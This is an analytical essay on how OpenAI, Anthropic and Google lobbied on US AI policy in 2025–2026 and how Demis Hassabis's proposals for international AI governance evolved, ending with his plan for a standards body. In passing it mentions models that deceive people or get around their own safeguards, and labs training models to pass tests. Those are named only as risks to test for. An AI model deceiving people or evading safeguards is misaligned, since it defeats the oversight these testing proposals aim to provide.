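OpenAI's first request was for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. OpenAI proposed letting companies join a "purely voluntary" partnership with the Commerce Department, sharing what they knew about their models and allowing the government to test them. In return, they would get classified information about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans, but which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024. Lehane conceded in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress.

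The China argument against state AI laws is that states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the laws slow down only one side. This is true, but it matters only if the laws slow American labs meaningfully. Lehane did not estimate how much money a law like SB 1047 would cost the labs or how long it would delay them. His count of 781 bills doesn't show this either, because it includes every bill related to AI, and a bill about deepfakes or hiring software would not delay the next model. In *OpenAI #11*, Zvi Mowshowitz granted that China could gain a critical advantage if the United States regulated as heavily as Europe, but he pointed out that every industry would like to say that rules help its foreign competitors.

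A better argument for preemption doesn't depend on China. A lab trains one model for all 50 states, so a single strict state can set the rules for the whole country, including on questions of national security. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, an opinion piece, made a similar argument but added that the harder job was writing the federal law. Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, told The Verge (2025) that OpenAI's proposal confused him, and the article noted that the proposal contained no national framework to replace the state laws. Ball joined the White House the next month and helped write the Action Plan.

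OpenAI had made a more complete version of this argument in its 2024 letter opposing SB 1047. It wrote that competitiveness and national security required federal rather than state rules, but it also supported President Biden's executive order on AI, which made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day in office, so by March 2025 OpenAI was asking Washington to remove state rules when the federal reporting requirement was already gone. This request is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition of democratic AI, which included holding developers accountable when they break common safety standards.

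### Exporting "democratic AI"

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and a few others could buy none. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move most middle-tier countries into the top one. Any country that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed little risk of leaking chips to China could qualify. Only countries with a record of leaks would stay in the middle tier.

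Lehane explained this in sales terms. America's "Total Addressable Market" was the whole world except China and its few allies, and its "Serviceable Addressable Market" was the countries that preferred to build on "democratic rails". The security argument is that countries that can't buy American AI will buy Chinese AI and come to depend on it. This is a reasonable long-term worry, since Huawei won much of the world's telecom business while Western governments paid little attention. It was less urgent in 2025, when Huawei could not make enough AI chips to meet China's own demand. Selling to more countries also creates more places from which chips can be diverted to China, although OpenAI proposed security rules for the data centers.

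OpenAI also wanted a global ban on "CCP-aligned AI infrastructure" such as Huawei chips, and wanted top-tier data centers to exclude Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks. Lehane called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could force it to manipulate its models. Mowshowitz objected that DeepSeek publishes its weights, so it can't change a copy that someone has already downloaded or collect data from it. He is right about existing copies, but DeepSeek's own app does send user data to China, and a lab could hide a flaw in a model before publishing it. The warning therefore justifies caution about the app and sensitive uses, but a broad ban would also rid OpenAI of a very cheap competitor.

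### Copyright as a matter of national security

OpenAI's most dramatic claim was about copyright. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data and American companies lost fair use protection, "the race for AI is effectively over". Fair use is the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and publishers and authors were suing OpenAI over whether it covers training an AI model. Later that month, Lehane made the same case in Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane* (2025) and added that the winner of the race "ends up building the AI rails for the world".

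Chinese labs may plausibly ignore foreign copyrights. But if a court rejected fair use, U.S. labs would not necessarily lose the data, because they could pay for it. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media organizations, proposed collaborative licensing in its own comment, according to Just Security.

By OpenAI's own account of scaling, even a real loss of data would not end the race. The submission repeats Altman's logarithmic rule, by which a model with half the resources loses about 30% of the intelligence that a tenfold increase would add. Labs make up a setback of that size with further spending, although the loss could be larger because books and journalism may be worth more than their share of the training text. Mowshowitz, who thought OpenAI's legal position on fair use was defensible, called the claim that the race would be over "patently absurd".

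Anthropic's experience also supports this. In September 2025 it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, and it remained a leading lab. The evidence is limited because the judge had already ruled that the training itself was fair use, but it shows that such a lab can survive a very large copyright settlement.

### Infrastructure and government adoption

The China argument is much stronger for electricity. Lehane wrote that a new transmission line can take ten years or more in the United States. In a paper that September, OpenAI (2025) reported that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of total US capacity. Much of that was solar and wind, which generate power only part of the time, and China's whole economy shares the new capacity. Still, China is building power plants fast enough that it is unlikely to run short of electricity for data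 centers, while the United States might.

This supports OpenAI's requests for faster permits and a "National Transmission Highway Act". It gives less support to the financial requests, which included tax credits, loans, and government commitments to buy computing power. Lehane argued that if Washington didn't act quickly, hundreds of billions of dollars would flow instead to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP". He offered no evidence that investors were choosing between American and CCP-backed projects. Mowshowitz thought private companies would happily pay for data centers once the government removed the obstacles to building them.

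OpenAI also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to put data centers' orders for gas turbines and transformers ahead of other customers'. Of its requests, this comes closest to an emergency measure, since a utility or hospital might have to wait longer for its equipment.

The last group of requests was about the government's own use of AI. Federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. OpenAI wanted a faster route, quicker security clearances for frontier labs, and money for custom models trained on classified data. Lehane justified these requests by pointing to China's ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military. This is a good reason to speed up military and intelligence work, but a weaker one for the rest of the government, where the better argument is that slow approval wastes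 money. One suggested criterion for the fast route was that the vendor have its own model in the top 20 of a recognized benchmark. OpenAI would easily have met this requirement, which would have excluded small companies building on someone else's model.

### Anthropic's submission

Anthropic (2025) used much of the same language, promising to help America "remain dominant over China and our other adversaries". But it also expected powerful AI, in Amodei's sense, as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and told the administration that such AI "will be built during this Administration". Most of its requests follow from that timeline.

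Anthropic's first request was that the government learn to test models for dangerous abilities. It reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at helping with some parts of biological weapons development, and that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions about such weapons even when the questioner was plainly malicious. Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, the government's small testing body, and to give the institute classified computing facilities and expert staff. It thought the law should require developers to test for critical risks if the evidence then showed them. OpenAI and Google wanted testing to stay voluntary.

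Both companies were open to wider chip controls on China. OpenAI suggested these could cover chips for running models at large scale, and Anthropic named Nvidia's H20. But Anthropic was stricter about sales to other countries. It wanted formal anti-smuggling agreements with high-risk countries before they could host more than 50,000 American chips. Buyers in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier could order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million, without a license, and Anthropic wanted a lower limit.

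Anthropic connected the export controls on chips to security at the labs. A Chinese agency that stole a finished model would get the product of the chips that the controls deny to China, so a single theft could undo much of the policy. Anthropic therefore asked for regular exchanges between labs and intelligence agencies, and new federal standards for protecting training clusters. The reasoning is sound even if a lead in AI would not last, because criminals could also use a stolen model.

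Anthropic also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. It estimated that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by then. China would add 50 gigawatts in six weeks at its 2024 pace. Anthropic warned that without the new power, American developers might move abroad, and that "some authoritarian regimes" were already courting them with cheap energy. It also wanted AI tools in every federal workflow that processes text, images, audio or video, and better statistics on AI's effects on jobs and the tax base.

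Anthropic's submission barely mentioned the possibility that people could lose control of AI, the danger that had led the company's founders to worry about AI. Amodei had raised it in his Paris statement a month earlier, but in the submission Anthropic only asked for a study of how to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models". Mowshowitz called Anthropic's suggestions a "least you can do" agenda, though with many thoughtful details.

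### Google's submission and the requests in common

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is the least dramatic of the three. Google mentioned AGI once. It wrote of a "global AI competition" but named China only in a passage on patents, where it complained that foreign companies could use wrongly granted patents to block American firms.

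| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier models | Override them for companies that join a voluntary partnership | No request | Override them |
| Copyright | Protect fair use, for national security | No request | Protect fair use and exceptions for data mining |
| Chip exports | Keep the three tiers, drop caps, admit more countries to the top | Restrict the H20 and tighten the middle tier | "Balanced" controls that burden American cloud companies less |
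| Government testing | Voluntary, with legal protection as the reward | Build the capacity now, and require tests if the evidence supports it | Voluntary, with one test at home that other countries accept |
| Electricity | Faster permits, new transmission lines, loans and purchase guarantees | Faster permits and 50 gigawatts by 2027 | Faster permits, new transmission lines and support for new energy technology |
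| Government use of AI | Faster approval and custom classified models | AI in every suitable workflow | Faster approval and systems that work with several vendors |

All three labs asked for more electricity, faster government purchasing and a federal office that tests models. Each lab would have gained customers or capacity from these measures, and the public might gain too.

OpenAI and Google both asked for preemption of state laws and for fair use, but Google did not invoke China. It argued that fair use spares developers long and unpredictable negotiations, and that conflicting state laws slow development. These are ordinary business arguments and may be good ones. Google could make the same requests without citing the Chinese threat, which suggests that the threat was not the reason for them. Anthropic, which was also facing copyright suits, asked for no relief.

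Other requests suited the business interests of the company making them. OpenAI, which had to raise outside money for its data centers, wanted public credit and purchase guarantees, especially for "newcomers" competing with the large cloud companies. Google, one of those companies, objected to the burdens the Diffusion Rule placed on cloud providers. It urged agencies to stop relying on "legacy vendors", a change that would help Google take government business from Microsoft. It also wanted the law not to hold developers responsible for what customers do with their models. Anthropic stood to gain from controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors, and from security standards that a well-funded lab could meet more easily than a small one.

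### From the October 2024 post to OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI sounded quite different five months earlier. On October 24, 2024, the Biden White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, and the same day OpenAI (2024) published its own approach, which did not name China. OpenAI wrote that democracies should "continue to take the lead" in AI, guided by freedom, fairness and respect for human rights. It praised the memorandum for setting guardrails, promised that internal teams would review every national security project, and repeated that its policies forbade using its technology to harm people or develop weapons.

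Both texts hold that democracies should lead, but in October guardrails were part of what made that lead democratic, while in March most rules were a burden that helped China. OpenAI's Economic Blueprint of January 2025 falls between them. *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, a hostile reading, ridiculed it for comparing AI regulation to laws that made someone walk in front of every car with a red flag. Between October and March, Trump won the election and DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI had opposed state regulation before either event, so the two events changed its arguments more than its position.

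On May 7, 2025, OpenAI turned the export part of its submission into a program called OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI (2025) offered to help other governments build domestic data centers, provide their citizens with a customized ChatGPT, and start a joint fund for local startups. In return, the partner countries would invest in Stargate in the United States. OpenAI planned ten partnerships at first, all in coordination with the US government. A note on security listed three principles for the program, including keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

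The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* nevertheless described the program as "rooted in democratic values". The Emirates had money, energy and the option of buying from China, so there was a strategic case for winning them as an ally, but that case does not depend on calling the program democratic. Two months before the deal, Anthropic had warned about authoritarian governments offering cheap energy and cited articles about the Middle East in a footnote. By 2026 the former British finance minister George Osborne was running the program, and OpenAI had extended it to education, health and cybersecurity.

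### The charge that security talk served to avoid regulation

The Intercept's *Whose National Security?* (2025) accused OpenAI of a "nationalist pitch" in which democratic AI meant little more than American AI. The article contrasted OpenAI's submission with a 2015 interview in which Altman had imagined AI "freely owned by the world", and noted that the word "humanity" never appeared in the submission. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that working closely with the US government was critical to the company's mission of benefiting all of humanity. The article disclosed that The Intercept was suing OpenAI over copyright.

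The fullest version of the charge comes from Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri, a law professor, describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules to win the AI race and plan to fix the problems later. He argues that this makes sense only on three assumptions:

- Extra speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Regulation slows innovation substantially.
- Getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer overall.

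Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Lehane also wrote that the American lead was narrowing, but he concluded that America could not risk slowing down, while Abiri concluded that speed gains very little. Abiri's conclusion is better unless a lead of a few months is decisive, which OpenAI did not try to show.

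Abiri's evidence that regulation does little harm to innovation is weaker. As he acknowledges, much of the research is about environmental rules, and it isn't obvious that AI labs would respond to regulation the way car makers did when they learned to cut emissions. Some AI rules would surely slow development, and a few are meant to.

Abiri's argument about safety weakens OpenAI's submission the most. He writes that rules such as risk evaluations for models and screening of DNA orders are themselves security measures, because they make it harder for terrorists to build a biological weapon. OpenAI sought relief from state rules on "frontier model security", so it was using national security to argue against the state laws most concerned with national security.

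Abiri is less fair to Anthropic. He presents its call to "identify and eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" as a plea for regulatory relief, but the sentence continues "at the federal agencies". The passage is about how the government buys and uses software, and Anthropic had not asked for an exemption from any safety law.

OpenAI gave its reasons again in an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) argued that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation "without improving safety", and asked readers to imagine the Space Race if California had tangled its aerospace industry in such rules. In the letter, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat companies that comply with federal and international safety frameworks as complying with state law. If those frameworks are demanding, this is a fair answer to the charge of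 avoiding regulation. The European Union's AI Act did impose obligations, but the American framework was still voluntary.

OpenAI has since changed its approach to state laws. With Congress deadlocked, Lehane told Politico in 2026 that the company was trying to create a national standard by getting big states to "mirror each other", which he called "reverse federalism". In July 2026 he praised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps toward a common baseline. This shift supports OpenAI's claim that it objected to inconsistent rules rather than to all rules, but it also undercuts the 2025 submission, in which OpenAI described state safety laws as one of China's strategic advantages.

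### What the Action Plan adopted

The administration published its plan on July 23, 2025. The text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), matches many of the labs' requests, but that doesn't prove the labs influenced it. For example, Trump had promised to expand the energy supply before any lab wrote to him.

The requests that all three labs made were the most successful. The plan called for exempting data center projects from some environmental reviews, opening federal land to them, and giving frontier models to every federal employee whose work could benefit. It also kept the government's testing body, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers, and testing remained voluntary.

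OpenAI got much of what it wanted on exports. The plan proposed packages of American chips, models and software for "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", without OpenAI's condition that those countries commit to democratic principles. It left out priority orders for turbines and government guarantees to buy computing power.

The administration's AI Action Plan included several measures Anthropic had asked for, including closer cooperation between labs and security agencies, studies of AI's effects on jobs, and stronger enforcement of chip controls, with possible ways to verify where chips are. Anthropic also welcomed the plan's funding for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. But the administration had just decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. Anthropic's response to the plan called for keeping the controls on the H20, because no Chinese chip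 matched its memory bandwidth, which limits how much computing a model can do while answering. Anthropic also wanted the government to require labs to publish their safety tests, which the plan did not do.

OpenAI and Google got less than they had asked for on state laws. The House had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May, but Congress left it out of the final budget law, as Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025) noted. The plan instead directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit funding where those rules might make the funding less effective. It also said the government would not interfere with "prudent laws". Anthropic had opposed the moratorium as too blunt, and said it would keep opposing such measures as long as the federal government failed to act.

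The plan did not address copyright. At the launch, however, Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from because "China's not doing it", according to TheWrap's *Trump Says It Is 'Not Do-able' for AI Companies to Pay*. Lehane had given the same reason in March. Trump's remark had no legal force, and fair use remained a question for the courts.

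## Demis Hassabis on international cooperation and democratic leadership

In its March 2025 submission, Google asked Washington for one American test of AI models that other countries would accept. Since 2023, Hassabis had been asking governments for much more, including international bodies to study, audit and perhaps even build the most advanced AI. But in February 2025 he had also signed a statement that democracies should lead in AI, on the same day that Google dropped its pledge not to build AI weapons.

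### Models from climate science, physics and nuclear inspection

In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, Hassabis said the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as the climate crisis, Milmo (2023) reported in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*. He wanted governments to start with "something like the IPCC", the UN panel that reports on climate science, and build up from there. According to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, he hoped to eventually see "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety", after the European physics laboratory, and maybe one day a body like the IAEA to audit AI systems. Fudzilla reported that he didn't think any of these models was "directly applicable" to AI but saw valuable lessons in them.

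In this version, the joint laboratory would have studied safety while companies went on building AI. In January 2026, Hassabis told Bloomberg that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came close, and he talked of an equivalent of CERN for the final steps (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). That idea is far more demanding, because an international project can take the final steps only if nobody else takes them first.

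The climate panel, which does no research of its own, requires the least from governments. Its scientists review published work, and governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to dismiss the findings later. AI already has something similar. Thirty countries backed the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, and the UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI that August.

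Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, partly because none of them could afford the largest particle accelerators alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, each has one vote on the governing council, and the laboratory publishes its results. Chatham House describes an AI coalition inspired by CERN as an increasingly prominent proposal among academics and policymakers. Unlike CERN's search for the Higgs boson, a joint AGI project would have commercial rivals from the start and produce something every defense ministry would want.

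CERN is also a weak precedent for cooperation between rivals. Most of its founders were Western European, and the Soviet Union and its allies set up their own institute at Dubna two years after CERN was founded. CERN signed an agreement with the Soviets in 1967, but it ended most of its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. The ITER fusion reactor in France is a better example, since the United States, China and Russia are building it together. It is more than a decade behind schedule, which its members can tolerate because none of them expects fusion to decide a war.

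Governments declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the amounts, install cameras and seals, and report anything missing. The agency's board can then refer the country to the UN Security Council. This works fairly well because bomb material is scarce and hard to make. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which few companies make and which fill large buildings. But an inspector who counts the chips in a data center doesn't learn what they are being used to train, and the finished model is easy to copy.

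An AI inspectorate would also be harder to negotiate than the IAEA because it would have to start with the United States and China, the two countries with the most computing power. The IAEA mostly checks countries that have no bomb, since the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers don't have to accept full inspections.

| Model | Its job in AI | What governments would give up | What Hassabis left open |
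|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Agree on the evidence about risks | The freedom to dismiss findings they have approved | Who would choose the scientists |
| CERN | Do joint safety research or, in the later version, finish AGI | Money, researchers and chips; in the later version, also their own AGI projects | Who would join, how they would vote, and who would stop other projects |
| IAEA | Audit advanced AI systems | Secrecy about their data centers and their best models | What inspectors could see, and the penalty for failing |

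Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, a February 2025 interview, noted that Hassabis had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate. He said only that governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part.

### The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint

The most thorough attempt to fill in the details came from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, in early 2025. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) proposed a public laboratory to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, funded mainly by the EU, member countries and private partners.

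Each member country would appoint one political representative to a governing board. Countries that paid more would get somewhat more voting power, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would choose the director and decide whether to admit new members and whether to release powerful models, but it would stay out of daily management, because politicians might otherwise steer money toward their own industries. Two independent panels of experts would audit the laboratory and advise the board.

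Petropoulos and colleagues also planned for the dangers of the laboratory's research. Universities and companies could join less sensitive projects, while laboratory staff would handle the most sensitive ones with very little outside help. The laboratory would at first publish its models for anyone to download. Once models became too risky for that, it would license the weights to qualified firms. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let customers use them only through a controlled service.

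The first members of this CERN for AI would be EU and European Economic Area countries, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Neither the United States nor China is on the list of founders. Other countries could join later at lower tiers. A heading in the blueprint describes the project as "an international institution that advances European goals". *CERN for AI*, an earlier report by the same think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, recommended partnerships with "like-minded non-EU countries".

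The budget of €10 billion to €12 billion a year looks small next to American spending. It is about a seventh of the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues replied that DeepSeek had succeeded with relatively few resources, so the richest competitor would not automatically win. They had a point, since at the prices Amodei gave for DeepSeek's chips, one year's budget would buy about half a million chips, ten times as many as DeepSeek had.

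So the laboratory might well have trained good models, but it could not have done what Hassabis later wanted, because the blueprint includes no proposal for anyone else to stop. Europe would join the race with a publicly owned competitor, perhaps a safer one, and the American and Chinese labs would carry on.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposed something closer to Hassabis's idea in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He imagined a coalition that starts small and keeps admitting more companies and countries. Its members would design very secure chips and data centers together and agree on a plan for taking AI safely beyond human intelligence. Because the coalition would include companies, it could bring in the labs that are racing. It would still have to persuade those in the lead to join, and they have the least to gain from sharing.

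### Google's change of principles

Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, signed the company's blog post *Responsible AI* on February 4, 2025. They wrote that countries were competing for AI leadership in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They believed "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They said companies and governments that shared these values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security".

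The post also introduced new AI principles, without mentioning what Google had removed from the old ones. The 2018 principles included a passage titled "AI applications we will not pursue", as Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. The passage ruled out weapons, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and surveillance that violates international norms. Google had adopted it after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon helping weapons systems identify targets, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google then left that project.

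Under the new principles, Google promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. This replaced a ban with Google's own judgment. An outsider who found a weapons contract could have shown that Google broke the old rule, but now Google can answer that it weighed the benefits and risks and approved the contract.

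When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a pledge that the company would never use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. In 2018 he signed a public pledge by researchers not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. By 2025 Google was selling services with DeepMind's AI to several militaries, including those of the United States and Israel.

Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked him that April whether he had compromised in order to build AGI. Hassabis said no, and gave several reasons for the change:

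- The world had become "a much more dangerous place", and nobody could assume any longer that democratic values would win.
- Working with governments also helped Google work with regulated industries such as banking and health care.
- Open models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama were "pretty good", and anyone could already use them for anything.
- Google was the best in the world at cyber defense and biosecurity, so helping with them was a "moral duty" and very important for the West.

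The last reason is the most appealing, but it doesn't explain the deletion. When Google announced the 2018 principles, it said it would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training and search and rescue, so it could have defended hospitals and power grids against hackers without removing the ban on weapons. The argument about open models shows only that armies could get ordinary AI even if Google refused to supply it, which is not a reason for Google to build them something better.

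The claim that the world has become more dangerous is a serious argument for building some weapons, and people who watched Russia invade Ukraine may well want democracies to have the best ones. But Hassabis didn't make that case openly. He told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", which is hard to accept when the company had just removed the most specific of them.

Some employees objected on Google's internal message board. One posted a picture of chief executive Sundar Pichai searching for "how to become weapons contractor?" Another used a comedy sketch about Nazi soldiers to ask, "Are we the baddies?" Business Insider reported these posts in an article that Kastle FM republished. The posts don't show how many people at Google agreed, and the reaction looks mild compared with 2018, when thousands of employees signed a protest letter. Two weeks after the change, a Senate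 letter to Pichai, which Senator Markey's office (2025) published, complained that the new principles raised "more questions than answers" and asked what Google would now build.

### Whether Hassabis had changed his mind

About a week after the blog post, Hassabis argued for global rules at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He told Axios that the need for them would grow as AGI came closer. "But it has to be international", he said. "Otherwise you'll get nations competing". He was not optimistic, because countries had already failed to cooperate on climate change, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration.

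He said much the same at a festival in London on June 2. He argued that AI crosses every border, so rules would mean little without some international cooperation. That cooperation was "looking quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", he said, according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'*. He also wanted "smart, adaptable regulation" that could change along with the technology.

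Hassabis still supported international cooperation, but he had changed his mind about military work. He more or less acknowledged this change when he told Perrigo what people could no longer take for granted.

The post could also be a company position that Hassabis merely signed. Google had customers in several armies and a new administration to please, and it owned the computing power he needed for AGI. This may well explain the timing, but it doesn't explain why he defended the change in his own words two months later, when an unwilling signatory could have said much less, or why he used arguments about the West that appear nowhere in the post.

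A third possibility is that Hassabis always wanted democracies to build the best AI and every country to accept the same safety rules. These goals are compatible, since a country can lead in aviation while following international air safety rules. In the April interview, he defended military work and asked for international standards within a few minutes, apparently seeing no conflict between them.

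This reading works for standards and audits, but not for a global CERN. If all countries took the final steps to AGI together, no group of countries would be leading. Hassabis could avoid the contradiction by limiting the project to democracies, as the Brussels blueprint nearly does, but China would then have a strong reason to continue its own project. He seems to have supported both a global project and democratic leadership without working out how they fit together.

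Hassabis also said much less than Altman or Amodei about what leadership would involve. The post doesn't mention China, propose chip controls or describe what democracies should do with a lead. Amodei's entente strategy depends on military superiority, while Hassabis and Manyika asked only that democracies lead and work together. Their position is therefore easier to reconcile with international cooperation, though it is hardly a strategy.

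### The exchange at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause to let regulation and society catch up if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. He answered, "I think so", but added that it would be no use unless the whole world agreed.

*Hassabis on the future of AI* reports that Robert Wright, who writes the Nonzero newsletter, objected that this was easy to say. A conditional promise commits the speaker to nothing if the condition will never be met. Hassabis could have made a stronger commitment by naming the rivals whose agreement would be enough for Google to stop. OpenAI at least stated in its 2018 Charter when it would stop competing, though that promise came to matter little.

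He then appeared on a panel with Amodei, and the World Economic Forum published a transcript. Hassabis said the world "vitally" needed an international understanding on minimum safety standards for deploying AI. He also thought a slightly slower pace might be good, "so that we can get this right societally". The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told the two men that a CERN-like organization was "a million years from where we are".

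Amodei thought AI might surpass people at everything in one or two years, but he too wanted more time and said he preferred Hassabis's forecast of AGI in five to ten. He argued that the labs couldn't slow down to match it, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. He wanted to stop selling chips to China instead. The race would then be "between me and Demis", and he was confident that they could work it out.

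Amodei's objection is strong against an agreement to slow down. A secret training run is hard to detect, and the country that cheats gains the lead that everyone else gave up. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is a bad precedent. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons program.

The objection is weaker against the standards Hassabis asked for, because they would cover AI that companies deploy. Anyone can test a product on the market, so someone would soon discover a violation. A government also has its own reasons to stop its companies from selling a model that explains how to make a virus. But such standards would do nothing about a model that an army keeps to itself, so they matter least to the balance of power even though they are the part of Hassabis's program that governments could most easily enforce.

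Even a government that could verify an agreement might distrust the other side's reasons for wanting one. Chinese officials could read that democracies should lead and conclude that international rules would preserve the American lead. Amodei's chip policy would confirm their suspicion. The best reply is that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles without trusting each other, relying on satellites and later on inspectors. However, they were close to equal by then, and neither had to accept second place.

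Amodei's plan also needs an agreement. Even if China dropped out of the race, OpenAI, Meta and xAI would each gain by continuing while Google and Anthropic slowed down. An agreement among American companies would be much easier to enforce than an international one, since one government could do it. Without the government's involvement, the companies might violate antitrust law by agreeing to hold back their products.

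Minton Beddoes also raised the charge of hypocrisy. When Amodei asked why they couldn't slow down, she answered, "Well, you could just slow down". Hassabis wanted the race to slow down, but he was also working hard to win it. Earlier on the panel, he had described bringing "intensity" and a "startup mentality" back to Google's research and said Google was shipping its models "more and more quickly".

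A lab that stops alone probably changes little, because its rivals continue, its best researchers leave for them, and it loses its influence over how the industry handles safety. This is the usual argument for continuing, and it may be why Hassabis kept going. But every lab can make this argument, including the most reckless one, so it doesn't show that a particular lab is racing for good reasons. A lab can show that by working for rules that would bind it too, as Hassabis did later that year.

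### The July 2026 plan for a standards body

At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, Hassabis called for a "U.S.-led standards body" working closely with "the international democratic community", as Brookings quoted him. At a closed lunch with Trump and other leaders, he and Amodei proposed a US-led coalition on AI rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Its sources attributed the idea of excluding China from the chip trade only to Amodei. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead, but the lunch ended without binding commitments. The G7 Research Group saw signs that the other members also wanted technological sovereignty.

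Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, set out the details in July. He wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", and that the labs were "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". Progress was outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology. He proposed that the United States create a standards body, which would work as follows:

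1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whether it is open or closed and wherever it comes from. Weaker models from startups and universities are exempt.
2. Labs voluntarily hand over their frontier models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body and federal agencies test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, deceive people, or get around its own safeguards. They update the tests often and eventually keep some secret, so that labs can't train their models to pass.
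4. Once the tests prove reliable, a model has to pass them before a lab can release it in the United States.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

Hassabis's model for an AI body was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization, funded by American stockbrokers, that writes rules for them and can fine or expel them. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Hassabis liked this model partly because an industry-funded body could afford top researchers and enough computing power for large tests. But FINRA gets its power from a federal law that requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. A voluntary AI body would lack that power until Congress or a regulator provided it.

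Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year. He called the government's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models in June "a bit of a wake-up call", since Washington had no settled procedure for such cases. Amodei wanted a government agency like the one that certifies aircraft, so the two men mainly disagreed about who should have the power to block a model.

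This plan is far more specific than anything Hassabis had said about CERN or the IAEA. It also partly answers the criticism that his calls for cooperation required no sacrifice from him, because the organization he was asking for could delay Google's own models. If the labs slowed down under federal supervision instead of through a private deal, that would also solve, or at least reduce, the antitrust problem from Davos.

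The essay, however, leaves out much of his earlier program. It doesn't propose a joint laboratory for the final steps to AGI, and it replaces international inspectors with American testers. Other countries come in at the end, when Hassabis hopes the framework will "spur the international community to reach a consensus", whereas in 2023 he wanted to begin with an agreement between countries.

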